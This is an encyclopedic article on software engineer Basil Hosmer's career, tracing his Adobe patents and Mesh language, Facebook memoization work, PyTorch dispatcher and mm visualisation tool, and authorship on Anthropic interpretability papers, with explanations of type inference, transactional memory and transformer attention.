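# Basil Hosmer: from programming languages and PyTorch to interpretability at Anthropic

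## Who is Basil Hosmer, and how is the career known?

Basil Hosmer is a software engineer who created the Mesh programming language at Adobe, worked on PyTorch at Meta (Facebook until 2021), and later joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. PyTorch is an open-source library for building and training neural networks. Most readers who come across the name will do so in research on how language models work internally. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for following a model's computation from a prompt to its output. Hosmer is tenth of the paper's 27 authors and is not among the eight marked as core contributors. Hosmer is also an author of the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published the same day.

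Hosmer's career is known from code repositories, patent records, one blog post and the author lists of research papers. None of these gives a job title or the dates when Hosmer changed companies.

### The dated record

The oldest traces of Hosmer's career are patents. Patent Leaderboard's *Basil C. Hosmer*, a page compiled from US patent data, lists nine Adobe patents and one Meta patent, although its opening sentence attributes all ten to Adobe. Grant dates are a poor guide to employment, because the patent office often takes years to process an application and the inventor may have left the company by then.

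The README in Adobe's repository, *The Mesh Programming Language*, names Basil Hosmer as the creator of Mesh. The entry *mesh* in kandi, a catalogue of open-source code, repeats the line under Adobe's name. Hosmer later added a dated note to the top of the README, signed "Basil", saying that Adobe was no longer actively developing Mesh and that the work would continue in Hosmer's own copy. It is unclear from the note whether Hosmer left Adobe at the same time.

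The main evidence for Hosmer's PyTorch years is PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023), a post on the project's official blog about mm, a tool for visualizing matrix multiplication. Hosmer's earliest dated credit at Anthropic is a short research note by six authors in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The update gives only the month, January; the exact day comes from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the team's publications. Author lists like these are good evidence that someone had contributed by a certain date, but they don't show when that person started.

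| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2009 | Grant of the first Adobe patent | Patent Leaderboard |
| 20 September 2013 | Note that active work on Mesh at Adobe is over | Hosmer |
| 3 March 2015 | Grant of the last Adobe patent | Patent Leaderboard |
| 14 April 2020 | Grant of the Meta patent | Patent Leaderboard |
| 25 September 2023 | Blog post on mm | PyTorch |
| 27 January 2025 | First dated Anthropic credit | Anthropic, RSS Parrot |
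| 27 March 2025 | Publication of *Circuit Tracing* | Ameisen and colleagues |

Hosmer therefore probably joined Anthropic in the sixteen months between the mm post and the January 2025 note. The start of that window is fairly solid, since the post's writer mentions, in the present tense, a team project on making transformers more efficient. The experiments in the note would have taken time, so Hosmer had presumably joined by late 2024. The team's leaders advertised open roles in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in April 2024, but nothing connects Hosmer with that round of hiring.

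The date of Hosmer's move from Adobe to Facebook is much less certain. Hosmer could still edit the README of Adobe's repository in September 2013, which suggests but doesn't prove that they still worked there. The application for the Meta patent must predate April 2020, and the move could have happened at any time between those two dates.

### Matching the records to one person

An account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, links the Adobe work to the PyTorch work. The account, bhosmer, holds both mm and a fork of Mesh, meaning a separate copy made from someone else's repository. Having a fork proves little by itself, because any user can make one, and at least one other user has a fork of Mesh with Hosmer's README intact. The history of the bhosmer fork is better evidence. GitHub's *The Mesh Programming Language* shows it 161 commits (saved changes) ahead of Adobe's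 version, with the latest from May 2021, as one would expect if this is the copy Hosmer promised to keep working on.

The evidence linking the account to mm is equally strong. In the PyTorch post, the writer discusses the tool in the first person, as its maker, and asks for comments in its repository. A reader's note on the post, also titled *Inside the Matrix* (2023), lists the post's address alongside that of the tool's reference guide, which is on a site belonging to the bhosmer account. The account therefore documents the connection between the fork of Mesh and the blog post, and only the identification of "bhosmer" as Basil Hosmer relies on the obvious reading of the username.

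Linking the patents to Hosmer requires inference, because they name a Basil C. Hosmer and the README and papers give no middle initial. The uncommon name and the same employer make it very likely that he is the creator of Mesh. The match is a little weaker for the single Meta patent. Patent Leaderboard groups that patent with the other nine, but this isn't further evidence, because the site appears to group inventors by name automatically. Its identifier for the inventor's profile is two letters of the first name, the surname and a number.

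The bhosmer GitHub account has forks of two repositories from Facebook's JavaScript work, a collection of utilities and a set of scripts for Flow, Facebook's type checker for JavaScript. These forks are some evidence for Hosmer's years at Facebook, though an outsider might well have them too.

It is an inference, though one safe enough to rely on, that the Basil Hosmer on the Anthropic papers is the one from PyTorch. The papers give a name and an affiliation, but none of the documents states that he is the same person. The evidence is the rarity of the name and the overlap in subject matter, since much of the mm post examines the inner workings of a language model and lists interpretability among the tool's uses. A second Basil Hosmer with the same skills and interests would be a remarkable coincidence.

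### Compilers and types

Hosmer's early work was on programming languages. A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions a machine can execute. Many compilers also check types, which are kinds of data such as whole numbers or text. A type system is the set of rules for which operations can be used on which types. Balabonski, Pottier and Protzenko (2016) write in *The Design and Formalization of Mezzo, a Permission-Based Programming Language* that a strongly typed language prevents certain mistakes by ensuring during compilation that every operation receives arguments of an appropriate type.

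Mesh uses static type inference, which means the compiler works out the types before the program runs, so the programmer doesn't have to write them down. Suppose a function takes an input *x* and returns *x* + 1, in a language where + applies only to numbers. The compiler can infer that *x* and the result must both be numbers. If another line passes the word "cat" to the function, the compiler rejects the program, even though nobody declared the type of *x*.

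### Tensors, PyTorch and matrix multiplication

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights and the data that pass through the network are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one dimension, a table has two, and a colour image has three (height, width and colour channel). According to the introductory course learnllm, PyTorch tensors, unlike ordinary arrays, can run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, and support automatic differentiation.

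Differentiation matters because it is how networks learn. After each prediction, the training program computes a single number *L* for how wrong the network was. It then needs to know, for every weight *w*, how much *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, which is the derivative of *L* with respect to *w*. It nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

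where η is a small step size. PyTorch records the operations that led to the prediction and works backwards through them to find all the derivatives, so researchers need not derive them by hand. Soumith Chintala, who led the project at Meta, described it in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025) as a software layer that powers the AI industry.

Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, or a tensor with two dimensions. To find the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product of *A* and *B*, one takes row *i* of *A* and column *j* of *B*, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the results:

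$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

If the first row of *A* is (1, 2) and the first column of *B* is (5, 7), the top-left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The rows of *A* must be as long as the columns of *B*, or the entries will not pair up.

Each calculation is simple, but a language model does an enormous number of them. Real models represent each piece of text with anything from 768 to more than 12,288 numbers, according to UC Berkeley D-Lab's *Matrix Multiplication in LLMs*. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a step in each layer that multiplies a row of 768 numbers by a table with 768 rows and 3,072 columns. For one piece of text, that step takes about 2.4 million multiplications of single numbers in each layer.

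### Transformers

GPT-2 and the Claude models are transformers. luma.gl's *Inside a Transformer* traces how data moves through this kind of model. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token.

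Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector, always by matrix multiplication: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query at position *i* with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it brings over:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

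Here *d* is the length of the query, and the weights *a* for each position add up to 1. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a head might give "cat" a high weight when it processes "it". The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers, and they behave quite differently from one another.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the artificial neurons. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and the layer could compute far less. Heads and MLP layers both add their output to the vector they started from, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers can read.

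### Mechanistic interpretability and its engineers

Training sets a transformer's weights, and the result is a program that works without anyone having designed its steps. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps. In the job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic describes the aim as discovering how a network's parameters map to meaningful algorithms, and compares the task to reverse engineering a binary computer program, one that exists only as machine code. A compiler translates readable source into machine code, so someone who has built one has worked on the same problem in the opposite direction.

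Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, apparently because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, which are learned units that often match a concept people can recognise.

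The mathematics of this is fairly simple, but doing it to a commercial model is hard, and much of the difficulty is engineering. *Sparse autoencoders*, a common type of auxiliary network, fit on one GPU when the model is small. *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the team's researchers, explains that the autoencoders for larger models did not fit, so the team had to work out how to divide the parameters among many GPUs. Anthropic gave a similar account of its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, from which it extracted millions of features. It described a scientific risk that a method proven on small models might fail on a large one, and the engineering challenge of the heavy parallel computing that models of this size required.

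In an earlier version of its advertisement for the role *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic told applicants that few things could speed up the research more than great infrastructure. The later version asks for five to ten or more years of building software and counts experience with GPUs or PyTorch as an advantage. Its sample projects include an interactive display of attention between tokens, which is close to what mm does, and a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of a model's internal activity. Ameisen and colleagues found that their own auxiliary networks performed significantly worse when trained on data that had not been shuffled token by token.

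## What did Hosmer build before PyTorch?

Hosmer's earliest datable work is a system for sending information to mobile phones. On 1 March 2004 Hosmer and several colleagues applied for three patents on it, which the US patent office granted in 2009 and 2010. A fourth patent, with the same title as one of the three, followed in 2011. Adobe owned these patents by the time they were granted, but Hosmer may have worked elsewhere in 2004, since companies often buy patents or the firms that hold them. Hosmer's other five Adobe patents date from 2012 to 2015 and concern software for building applications from data models.

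### Sending data to phones

Getting information onto a phone in 2004 was slow. Text messages held only about 160 characters. In *System and method for developing information for a wireless information system* (2010), Hosmer, Connolly and colleagues describe web browsing on a phone as "click-and-wait". Many providers charged by the minute, so users paid for the waiting too. A product called AvantGo avoided the delay by saving whole web pages onto the device while it had a connection, but the saved pages went out of date.

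The inventors' answer was to put a server between the subscribers and the companies that supply data. Suppose one subscriber follows the basketball teams of Boston and Chicago, and another follows Chicago and Denver. The server collects both lists and merges them into one: Boston, Chicago, Denver. It sends the sports provider a single request for that merged list and gets three scores back. Then it works out which of the scores each subscriber asked for, and sends each phone only those. If $P_u$ is the set of items that subscriber *u* has chosen, the provider has to supply only the union of all the sets:

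$$S = P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots \cup P_n$$

With two subscribers, this saves one score out of four. With 10,000 subscribers who each follow two of thirty teams, the provider sends at most 30 scores instead of 20,000. In some versions of the method, the server also checks, before sending anything, which subscribers are connected and which have exceeded their bandwidth limit.

*Mobile rich media information system* (Morris, MacDonnell and colleagues, 2010) covers the phone's side of the same design. The user subscribes to channels. Each channel has its own block of the phone's memory to store its data and a small application to display it. New data replaces the old in that block, and the application draws the screen from the local copy, so the user doesn't wait for a download. To save bandwidth, the server normally sends only what has changed. A channel can't read another channel's block.

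Hosmer is listed first among the seven inventors on the server patent and is one of twelve on the phone patent. This may mean Hosmer had a larger role on the server side, although inventors can be listed in any order.

### Applications from data models

A data model describes the things an application deals with, such as customers and orders, and how they relate. If the description is precise enough, software can use it to produce much of the application, so the programmer doesn't have to repeat the same definitions for the database, the server and the screen. Three of Hosmer's five patents in this area, all with Edward Solovey, concern components built from such models and ways of running them on a server.

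The other two, both from 2012, are more informative about Hosmer's own ideas, because Patent Leaderboard lists no co-inventors for them. Their titles refer to "behavioral data models", one with "derived properties" and one with "variants". These are fairly standard terms, though the patents may use them more narrowly. A derived property is one that the software calculates from other properties, as when a model of an order defines the total as unit price times quantity. A variant is presumably an alternative version of a model, such as an order with an extra tax field for some countries.

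Derived properties raise a problem that came up again in Hosmer's work at Facebook. If the quantity changes to 4, the total has to become 32. The software can recalculate the total each time it is requested, but this wastes computation when the calculation is long and the inputs rarely change. Or it can store the total, but then it has to record that the total depends on the quantity and discard the stored value when the quantity changes.

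### Mesh: functions and types

Mesh was the Adobe project most clearly Hosmer's own. He describes it as a general-purpose programming language and lists its main features as functional idioms, inferred static types, and an approach to concurrency that combines managed mutability with software transactional memory (STM).

Functional programmers build programs largely out of functions that compute a result from their inputs and change nothing else. To raise every price in a list by ten per cent, a programmer applies a function to each price and gets a new list, leaving the old one unchanged. This makes programs easier to reason about, because changing the prices doesn't affect other code that uses the old list. Functions are also ordinary values, so one function can take another as an input.

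Type inference gets more interesting in such a language. Take a function *twice*, whose inputs are a function *f* and a value *x*, and which returns *f*(*f*(*x*)). A typical inferring compiler would reason as follows. Let *a* stand for the unknown type of *x*. The program applies *f* to *x*, so *f* must accept an *a*. Let *b* stand for whatever type *f* returns. The program then passes that result to *f* a second time, and *f* accepts only an *a*, so *b* and *a* must be the same type. The compiler has worked out that

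$$\text{twice} : (a \to a) \times a \to a$$

The function *twice* takes a value and a function whose input and output both have that value's type. It works with a function that doubles numbers or one that reverses text. If the programmer passes it a function that turns the number 7 into the word "seven", the compiler rejects the program, because the second call would receive text instead of a number.

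### Mesh: sharing data between threads

Concurrency is the harder part of the design. A concurrent program has several threads, or sequences of instructions, that run at the same time and may use the same data. Any number of threads can safely read data that never changes. The difficulty comes from mutable data, which a program can alter in place. In languages with managed mutability, most values are fixed, and the programmer has to put anything changeable in a marked container that the language manages.

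Suppose a theatre has 5 seats left, and two threads handle orders at the same moment, thread A for 3 seats and thread B for 4. Both read the count as 5, which is enough for either order. Thread A writes back 2, and thread B writes back 1. The theatre has now sold 7 seats when it had only 5, and the count is wrong.

The traditional remedy is a lock. A thread takes the lock before it touches the count and releases it afterwards, and other threads wait until then. Locks work, but the programmer has to remember to use them everywhere they are needed. They can also cause deadlock, in which two threads each hold a lock the other needs and neither can continue.

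STM borrows a different remedy from databases. The programmer marks a block of code as a transaction, and the language makes sure that the block takes effect either completely or not at all, as if no other thread had interfered. Designs differ in how they do this. A common one gives every shared value a version number. A transaction notes the version of everything it reads and keeps its changes private until the end. It then checks whether any of those versions have moved on. If none have, it commits, meaning that it publishes all its changes at once. Otherwise it discards its work and starts again. With this design, the two orders might run like this:

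| Step | Order A (3 seats) | Order B (4 seats) | Shared count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 5 at version 1 | Reads 5 at version 1 | 5, version 1 |
| 2 | Prepares a new count of 2 | Prepares a new count of 1 | 5, version 1 |
| 3 | Finds version 1 and commits | | 2, version 2 |
| 4 | | Finds version 2, discards its work and restarts | 2, version 2 |
| 5 | | Reads 2 and turns down the order | 2, version 2 |

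Thread B has to repeat the whole block. If it had redone only the last step, the subtraction, it would have sold four seats when there were two.

STM adds overhead because the language must keep track of versions, and it wastes much of the threads' work when many of them compete for the same data. A transaction also can't safely do anything irreversible. If the block for order B had emailed a ticket before its check failed, discarding the work wouldn't unsend the email.

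This is a good reason to combine STM with Mesh's other features. A function that only computes a result can safely run again, so functional code suits transactions well. Managed mutability also helps, because the language has to track only the marked containers. The features Hosmer lists therefore seem to form a single design, with each making the next more practical.

### How far Mesh got

Mesh was an early prototype when Adobe stopped working on it in 2013. In the README, Hosmer rated it "pre-Alpha", meaning it wasn't ready even for testers, and warned that it had almost no documentation and wasn't much fun to explore yet. But it did run, and users could build the compiler with standard Java tools, open an interactive shell, and load demonstration programs from it.

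The repository's statistics suggest that Hosmer and any collaborators had written a fair amount of Mesh code by then. GitHub's automatic count labels 78 per cent of the code as Java, which is presumably the compiler, and nearly all the rest as Objective-C and MATLAB. Those last two labels are probably mistakes. Both languages use file names ending in .m, as do Limbo and M, two obscure languages that appear in the count for the later fork. The simplest explanation is that Mesh programs also end in .m and that GitHub, which had no category for Mesh, labelled them as other languages with the same ending. If so, about a fifth of the code in the repository is in Mesh.

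Hosmer kept working on the language for years without Adobe. A mirror of the fork's GitHub page shows files and folders that Hosmer last changed in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2021. But there is little sign that Hosmer was looking for users. The fork has no published releases, and its README has shrunk to a heading, the licence terms and the words "TODO update". Mesh seems to have become a long-running personal project, and probably a way to try out ideas.

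### Reusing results at Facebook

Hosmer has one patent from Facebook, "Tracking and reusing function results", shared with Mathew Hostetter and Aaron Orenstein. Reusing function results is called memoization. The first time a program calls a function on some inputs, it stores the answer in a table, and when the same inputs come up again, it looks the answer up. This is simple as long as the answer depends only on inputs that never change. When a function reads data that can change, the program also needs invalidation, a way to find and discard stored answers that are no longer right. The word "tracking" in the title seems to refer to invalidation.

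An online shop might have a function that adds up the prices in a customer's basket. The basket holds two packets of tea at 4 each and a mug at 9, so the function returns 17. The system records everything the function reads as it runs: the contents of the basket, the price of tea and the price of the mug. It stores this list with the answer.

If the shop then changes the price of a lamp, nothing happens, because the lamp isn't on the list. If tea goes up to 5, the system looks for stored answers that depend on the price of tea, finds the basket total and discards it. The next request runs the function again and gets 19. The system also has to discard any results that depend on the total, such as the checkout page that displays it.

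The idea was well established by then. Heydon, Lampson and Levin (2000), in *Method and apparatus for caching the results of function applications*, had patented a version of it for the computer maker Compaq. Their cache finds stored results in two stages, using a primary key that is fixed in advance and a secondary key that the system assigns dynamically. The full title refers to "dynamic, fine-grained dependencies". Fine-grained tracking matters because a function may use only a small part of a large input. If a function takes a customer's whole record but reads only the name, a change of address shouldn't invalidate the stored result.

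Memoization goes wrong with two kinds of function. The first does something besides returning an answer, such as sending an email, and when the program reuses the stored answer, the email isn't sent. The second reads a source that changes without notifying the system, such as the clock, so the system can't detect when the stored answer is out of date. A programmer can try to avoid both by hand, but one oversight produces wrong answers with no error message.

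### Skip and Hosmer's possible part in it

Skip was an experimental programming language that Facebook developed from 2015 to 2018. Facebook's *A programming language to skip the things you have already computed* (2018) gives its main goal as correct and efficient memoization with invalidation. Skip's compiler uses the type system to track which values can change and which functions have side effects (effects other than returning a result). If the compiler can prove that a function has none, the programmer can choose to memoize it, and the language discards outdated answers. The compiler also separates data sources that can report changes from those that can't.

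Skip and Mesh both mix functional programming with controlled mutability and check types before the program runs. Mesh uses STM, which lets threads share mutable data and resolves conflicts as they occur. Skip prevents these conflicts by not letting asynchronous code refer to mutable data at all. Both languages have a similar underlying requirement, since it must be safe to rerun a transaction in Mesh and to reuse a memoized function's result in Skip without calling the function again.

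Hosmer may well have worked on Skip, but the evidence is circumstantial. The best evidence is a September 2018 change to the Skip repository with the description "s/aorenste/verlaguet", which is programmers' shorthand for replacing the first name with the second. The second is Julien Verlaguet, Skip's main designer, who went on maintaining it as a side project. The first looks like a username for Aaron Orenstein, a co-inventor on the patent. If it is, at least one of the patent's three inventors was involved with Skip, and the patent probably came out of that work or something close to it.

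The description of the Skip team also fits Hosmer, but only loosely. Facebook says the team included senior contributors to eight earlier systems, among them ActionScript, the scripting language of Adobe's Flash, and Flow, the type checker whose scripts Hosmer forked on GitHub. Plenty of other engineers had a similar background. The README names only Verlaguet, so even if Hosmer did contribute, Skip wasn't their language in the way that Mesh was.

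## What did Hosmer make while working on PyTorch?

Hosmer worked on the code that decides how PyTorch carries out each operation, and also built two tools of their own: mm, which draws matrix multiplication in three dimensions, and fold, an experimental array library. The clearest evidence of work on PyTorch itself is a commit from about 2021, *extract dispatch keys from optional Tensors (unboxed) (#58296)*. Its record lists Basil Hosmer as the author and bhosmer as the account that imported the change, which directly links the name to the username.

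### The dispatcher

When a program asks PyTorch to add two tensors, code called the dispatcher chooses among several versions of addition. One runs on the main processor (CPU), another runs on a GPU, and another records the operation so that PyTorch can work out derivatives later. Aaron Orenstein, a co-inventor on Hosmer's memoization patent, has written about the dispatcher too, in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (2026). Its byline includes the username aorenste, which also appears in the Skip commit, so at least one of the patent's inventors was almost certainly involved with Skip.

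As ezyang (the PyTorch developer Edward Yang) explains in *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher*, every operation has a table of implementations, each filed under a dispatch key such as CPU or Autograd (automatic differentiation). Each tensor carries a set of keys. The dispatcher merges the sets from all the tensors in a call, adds keys for any special modes, removes any excluded keys, and runs the implementation for the highest-priority key that remains:

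$$k = \text{highest}\big((K_1 \cup \dots \cup K_n \cup M) \setminus E\big)$$

Here $K_1$ to $K_n$ are the tensors' keys, *M* holds the keys for modes, and *E* holds the excluded keys. When PyTorch adds two CPU tensors that need derivatives, the merged set is {Autograd, CPU}. Autograd has priority, so its code runs first. It records the operation, adds Autograd to *E* and calls addition again. Now only CPU is left, so PyTorch adds the numbers.

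This goes wrong if the dispatcher misses a tensor. An optional tensor is one the caller may leave out, such as the bias, a set of numbers that some network layers add at the end. Judging by its title, Hosmer's commit made the dispatcher collect keys from optional tensors as well. The commit message gives no reason, but a colleague's later fix for lists of optional tensors helps explain the problem. *Fix Dispatching not considering List[Optional[Tensor]] for dispatch (#60787)* describes a program that looked up entries in an ordinary tensor using positions from a "batched" tensor, which stands for many separate inputs at once. The dispatcher took no keys from the positions, so it never chose the batched code. After the fix, the colleague's test program stopped with an error because nobody had written a batched version of the lookup. This was the intended result, since it showed that the dispatcher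 was now going to the right row of the table.

"Unboxed" in Hosmer's title refers to ordinary C++ calls, where each kind of argument keeps its own format. In a boxed call, PyTorch wraps all arguments in one common format so that one piece of code can serve many operations. Hosmer, under the username bhosmer, also reviewed Yang's *Add support for boxed functors (#62658)*, a step towards letting people register implementations from Python. People usually review code they know well, so Hosmer was probably more involved with the dispatcher than one small commit suggests.

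### fold and ragged arrays

PyTorch uses two short lists, the shape and the strides, to describe how it stores a tensor. If the numbers 1 to 6 are stored in a line and the shape is (2, 3), the tensor has two rows of three. The strides are then (3, 1), because the next row starts three places along and the next column one place along. PyTorch can swap the rows and columns without moving the stored numbers, by changing the shape to (3, 2) and the strides to (1, 3). Programmers call the resulting tensor a view.

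A shape of this kind can describe only rectangles, and real data is often ragged, with rows of different lengths. Suppose a program has to store three sentences of three, one and two words. It could pad them all to three words and waste three places out of nine. Or it could store the six words in a line and keep a record of where each row begins:

| Row | Words | Length | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
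| 0 | the, cat, slept | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | stop | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | it, rained | 2 | 4 |

Word *j* of row *i* is at position start(*i*) + *j*, counting from zero, so "rained" is at 4 + 1 = 5. Each start is the sum of the lengths of the earlier rows, so either column is enough to work out the other.

The aim of bhosmer's *fold* is to extend shapes and strides to arrays like this one, while still describing rectangular arrays in the usual way. Storing a separate length for every row would take a lot of space in a large array, so fold encodes regular patterns compactly. It can describe the lengths of a million rows of three words each with little more than the number 3. The size of the description depends on how irregular the array is.

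Hosmer also wanted to reduce the many ways of indexing an array to a few independent choices. A program can take values out of an array or put them in. It can do this immediately or defer the work until the values are needed. And it can specify positions by listing them, such as 0 and 2, or by marking each position yes or no, as in (yes, no, yes). This resembles programming language design, where a few features that combine well can replace many special cases.

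fold remained a prototype. Hosmer wrote it in Python with PyTorch tensors for storage and didn't attempt to integrate it fully into PyTorch. Other PyTorch developers were interested in nonrectangular data too, and ezyang mentions one such effort, NestedTensor, in a reply to a reader. Nothing connects fold to it.

### A matrix product as a block

mm is the best known of Hosmer's own projects. In one undated copy of the GitHub profile it had 110 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, against 14 for Mesh and 11 for fold. The byline of the official blog post is blank, but the post's links to Hosmer's account leave little doubt about who wrote it.

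Textbooks usually draw a matrix product as flat tables, which leaves out the individual multiplications. The premise of the PyTorch post is that matrix multiplication is really a three-dimensional operation. Take the product *C* = *AB*, where

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every multiplication involves a row *i* of *A*, a column *j* of *B*, and a position *k* along both. Those three numbers give it a place in a block:

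$$P_{ijk} = A_{ik} B_{kj}, \qquad C_{ij} = \sum_k P_{ijk}$$

The block has eight points in two layers, one for each value of *k*. Adding the layers gives the answer:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 15 & 18 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 16 \\ 28 & 32 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

mm draws *A*, *B* and *C* on three faces of the block. Faces that meet must have the same length along the edge they share, so the rule about which matrices one can multiply becomes a matter of whether the pieces fit.

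There are several standard ways to organise a matrix multiplication, and in the block they are different ways of cutting up the same eight products:

| Method | Held fixed | Products | What they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | *i* = 1, *j* = 1 | 5, 14 | One entry of *C*: 19 |
| Matrix times vector | *j* = 1 | 5, 14 and 15, 28 | First column of *C*: 19, 43 |
| Vector times matrix | *i* = 1 | 5, 6 and 14, 16 | First row of *C*: 19, 22 |
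| Outer product | *k* = 1 | 5, 6 and 15, 18 | One layer of the sum for all of *C* |

mm animates each method as a line or plane sweeping through the block. The slices have recognisable patterns. In the matrix-times-vector slice, for example, the columns are those of *A* multiplied by 5 and by 7, which is why such slices have vertical stripes when *A* is large and random.

Outer products help explain rank, the number of independent rows in a matrix. In the first layer above, the second row is three times the first, so the layer has rank 1. The second layer also has rank 1, but their sum has rank 2. A block with only a few layers can therefore produce only a low-rank matrix, however large its faces are. The post applies this to LoRA, a method for adapting a trained model efficiently. Instead of adjusting all 16,384 numbers in a 128 × 128 matrix, one could train a 128 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 128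 matrix, 1,024 numbers in all, and add their product to the original. However, this adjustment can have a rank of at most 4.

### Inside an attention head

To draw a longer calculation, mm joins blocks together. The face that holds the result of one multiplication is also an input face of the next. The post uses this to draw a whole attention head from the smallest GPT-2, with the model's real weights and a 256-token sample of text. The head computes six matrix products:

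$$Q = XW_Q, \quad K^T = W_K^T X^T, \quad V = XW_V$$

$$A = \text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d}), \quad H = AV, \quad \text{out} = HW_O$$

*X* is the input, with one row per token, and softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights. The finished drawing resembles a windmill, with the products that involve the weight matrices as its blades and the two that compute and apply the attention weights as its hub. The block for *Q* alone has 256 × 768 × 64 points, or about 12.6 million multiplications.

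Hosmer chose the head at layer 5, position 4 (counting from zero) because its behaviour is common. Its attention grid has a bright diagonal, which means most tokens draw mainly on the tokens just before them. The first column is also bright, so every token draws somewhat on the first token of the text. The dominant source shifts back and forth between these two, and the shifts become slower later in the sequence.

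Many columns of *Q* and *K* are nearly constant from token to token. Hosmer inferred that only a fairly small part of the vectors might matter, and the team was trying to use this to make transformers more efficient. The arithmetic supports the idea for *K*. If a column of *K* has the same value for every token, it adds the same amount to all the scores in a given row, which doesn't change the weights after softmax. For example, scores of 1 and 3 give exactly the same weights as scores of 6 and 8. A constant column of *Q*, however, can favour certain tokens regardless of which token the query comes from. Something like this may partly explain why the first token gets so much attention.

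By contrast, a head in the first layer, at position 2, spreads its attention almost evenly, so its output at each token is close to an average of all the values so far. Large parts of that output barely change from one end of the text to the other. Hosmer suspected that the model could get the same information by "less lavish" means, but was puzzled that the output was so uniform when each row averages a different stretch of text. Part of the explanation may be that each new value has less effect on a running average as the text gets longer. The 200th value moves the average only 1/200 of the way toward itself. This doesn't explain the uniformity in the first few rows, where each new value still has a large effect.

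These pictures show the arithmetic and its patterns, but not what the numbers represent in the model. For example, the bright first column could carry information about the start of the text or harmlessly absorb the head's surplus attention, and the grid would look much the same either way. Some visible details have no effect on the model. Doubling a column of *Q* and halving the matching column of *K* would change the colours but leave every attention score the same. Finding out what the numbers represent takes other methods, such as the attribution graphs Hosmer later worked on at Anthropic.

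Hosmer addressed the narrower problem that each picture comes from a single piece of text. They reported that heads kept their characteristic patterns, though not identically, over a decent collection of samples. They were also using an explorer built on mm to classify all the heads in the model, which would have been a more systematic study than the two examples in the post.

### Papers on making transformers cheaper

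In the first half of 2024, Hosmer was an author of three papers about transformer efficiency, listed as affiliated with FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. Hosmer was therefore probably still at Meta at the start of that year and most likely moved to Anthropic later in 2024, though this isn't certain because an affiliation can also reflect where someone did the work. The papers may have grown out of SysML ATOM, the efficiency project in the mm post, but they don't describe Hosmer's individual contribution.

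The subject of one of them follows closely from a problem in the post. Attention over a long text produces a huge grid of scores, so fast methods divide the grid into tiles. In mm this looks like a simple cut through the block, but Hosmer pointed out a complication: softmax has to normalise each row across all its tiles before the next multiplication can finish. FlashAttention, a widely used method, handles this by keeping a running total and rescaling it as new tiles arrive. Suppose the scores in a row are 1, 2 and 3, and the first tile holds the 1 and the 2. To keep the numbers small, the program measures scores from the largest so far:

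$$e^{1-2} + e^{2-2} \approx 1.368$$

When the program reaches the 3, it uses 3 as the new reference point. It multiplies the old total by $e^{2-3}$, which gives 0.503, and adds 1 for the new score. The result, 1.503, is the same total it would have got by processing the whole row at once.

With exact arithmetic, the method gives the same answer as ordinary attention, but computers round numbers, and each rescaling can introduce more rounding. In *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) asked whether this rounding might contribute to the sudden jumps in error that sometimes interrupt the training of large models. They rebuilt the method so that they could vary its precision, and found that in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, it produced about ten times as much deviation as ordinary attention. Larger tiles reduced the deviation and longer sequences increased it,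 as one would expect if rescaling is the cause.

They then trained an image-generating model with each kind of attention and compared the weights. The difference was two to five times smaller than the one caused by training at lower precision. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because a model's weights can be fairly typical on average even if it has a sudden jump. Golden and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't answered the question posed in the paper's title.

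In *CHAI*, Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024) built on the idea that attention heads do redundant work. In LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 32 heads per layer, they found groups of heads with nearly identical attention patterns, including several that all focused on the first token. Their method runs all the heads on the first five tokens of a request, groups those that behave alike, and from then on computes the attention pattern once per group. An earlier analysis of 1,024 text samples determines the number of groups in each layer. The method made models up to 1.73 times as fast without retraining and reduced accuracy by at most 3.2 per cent.

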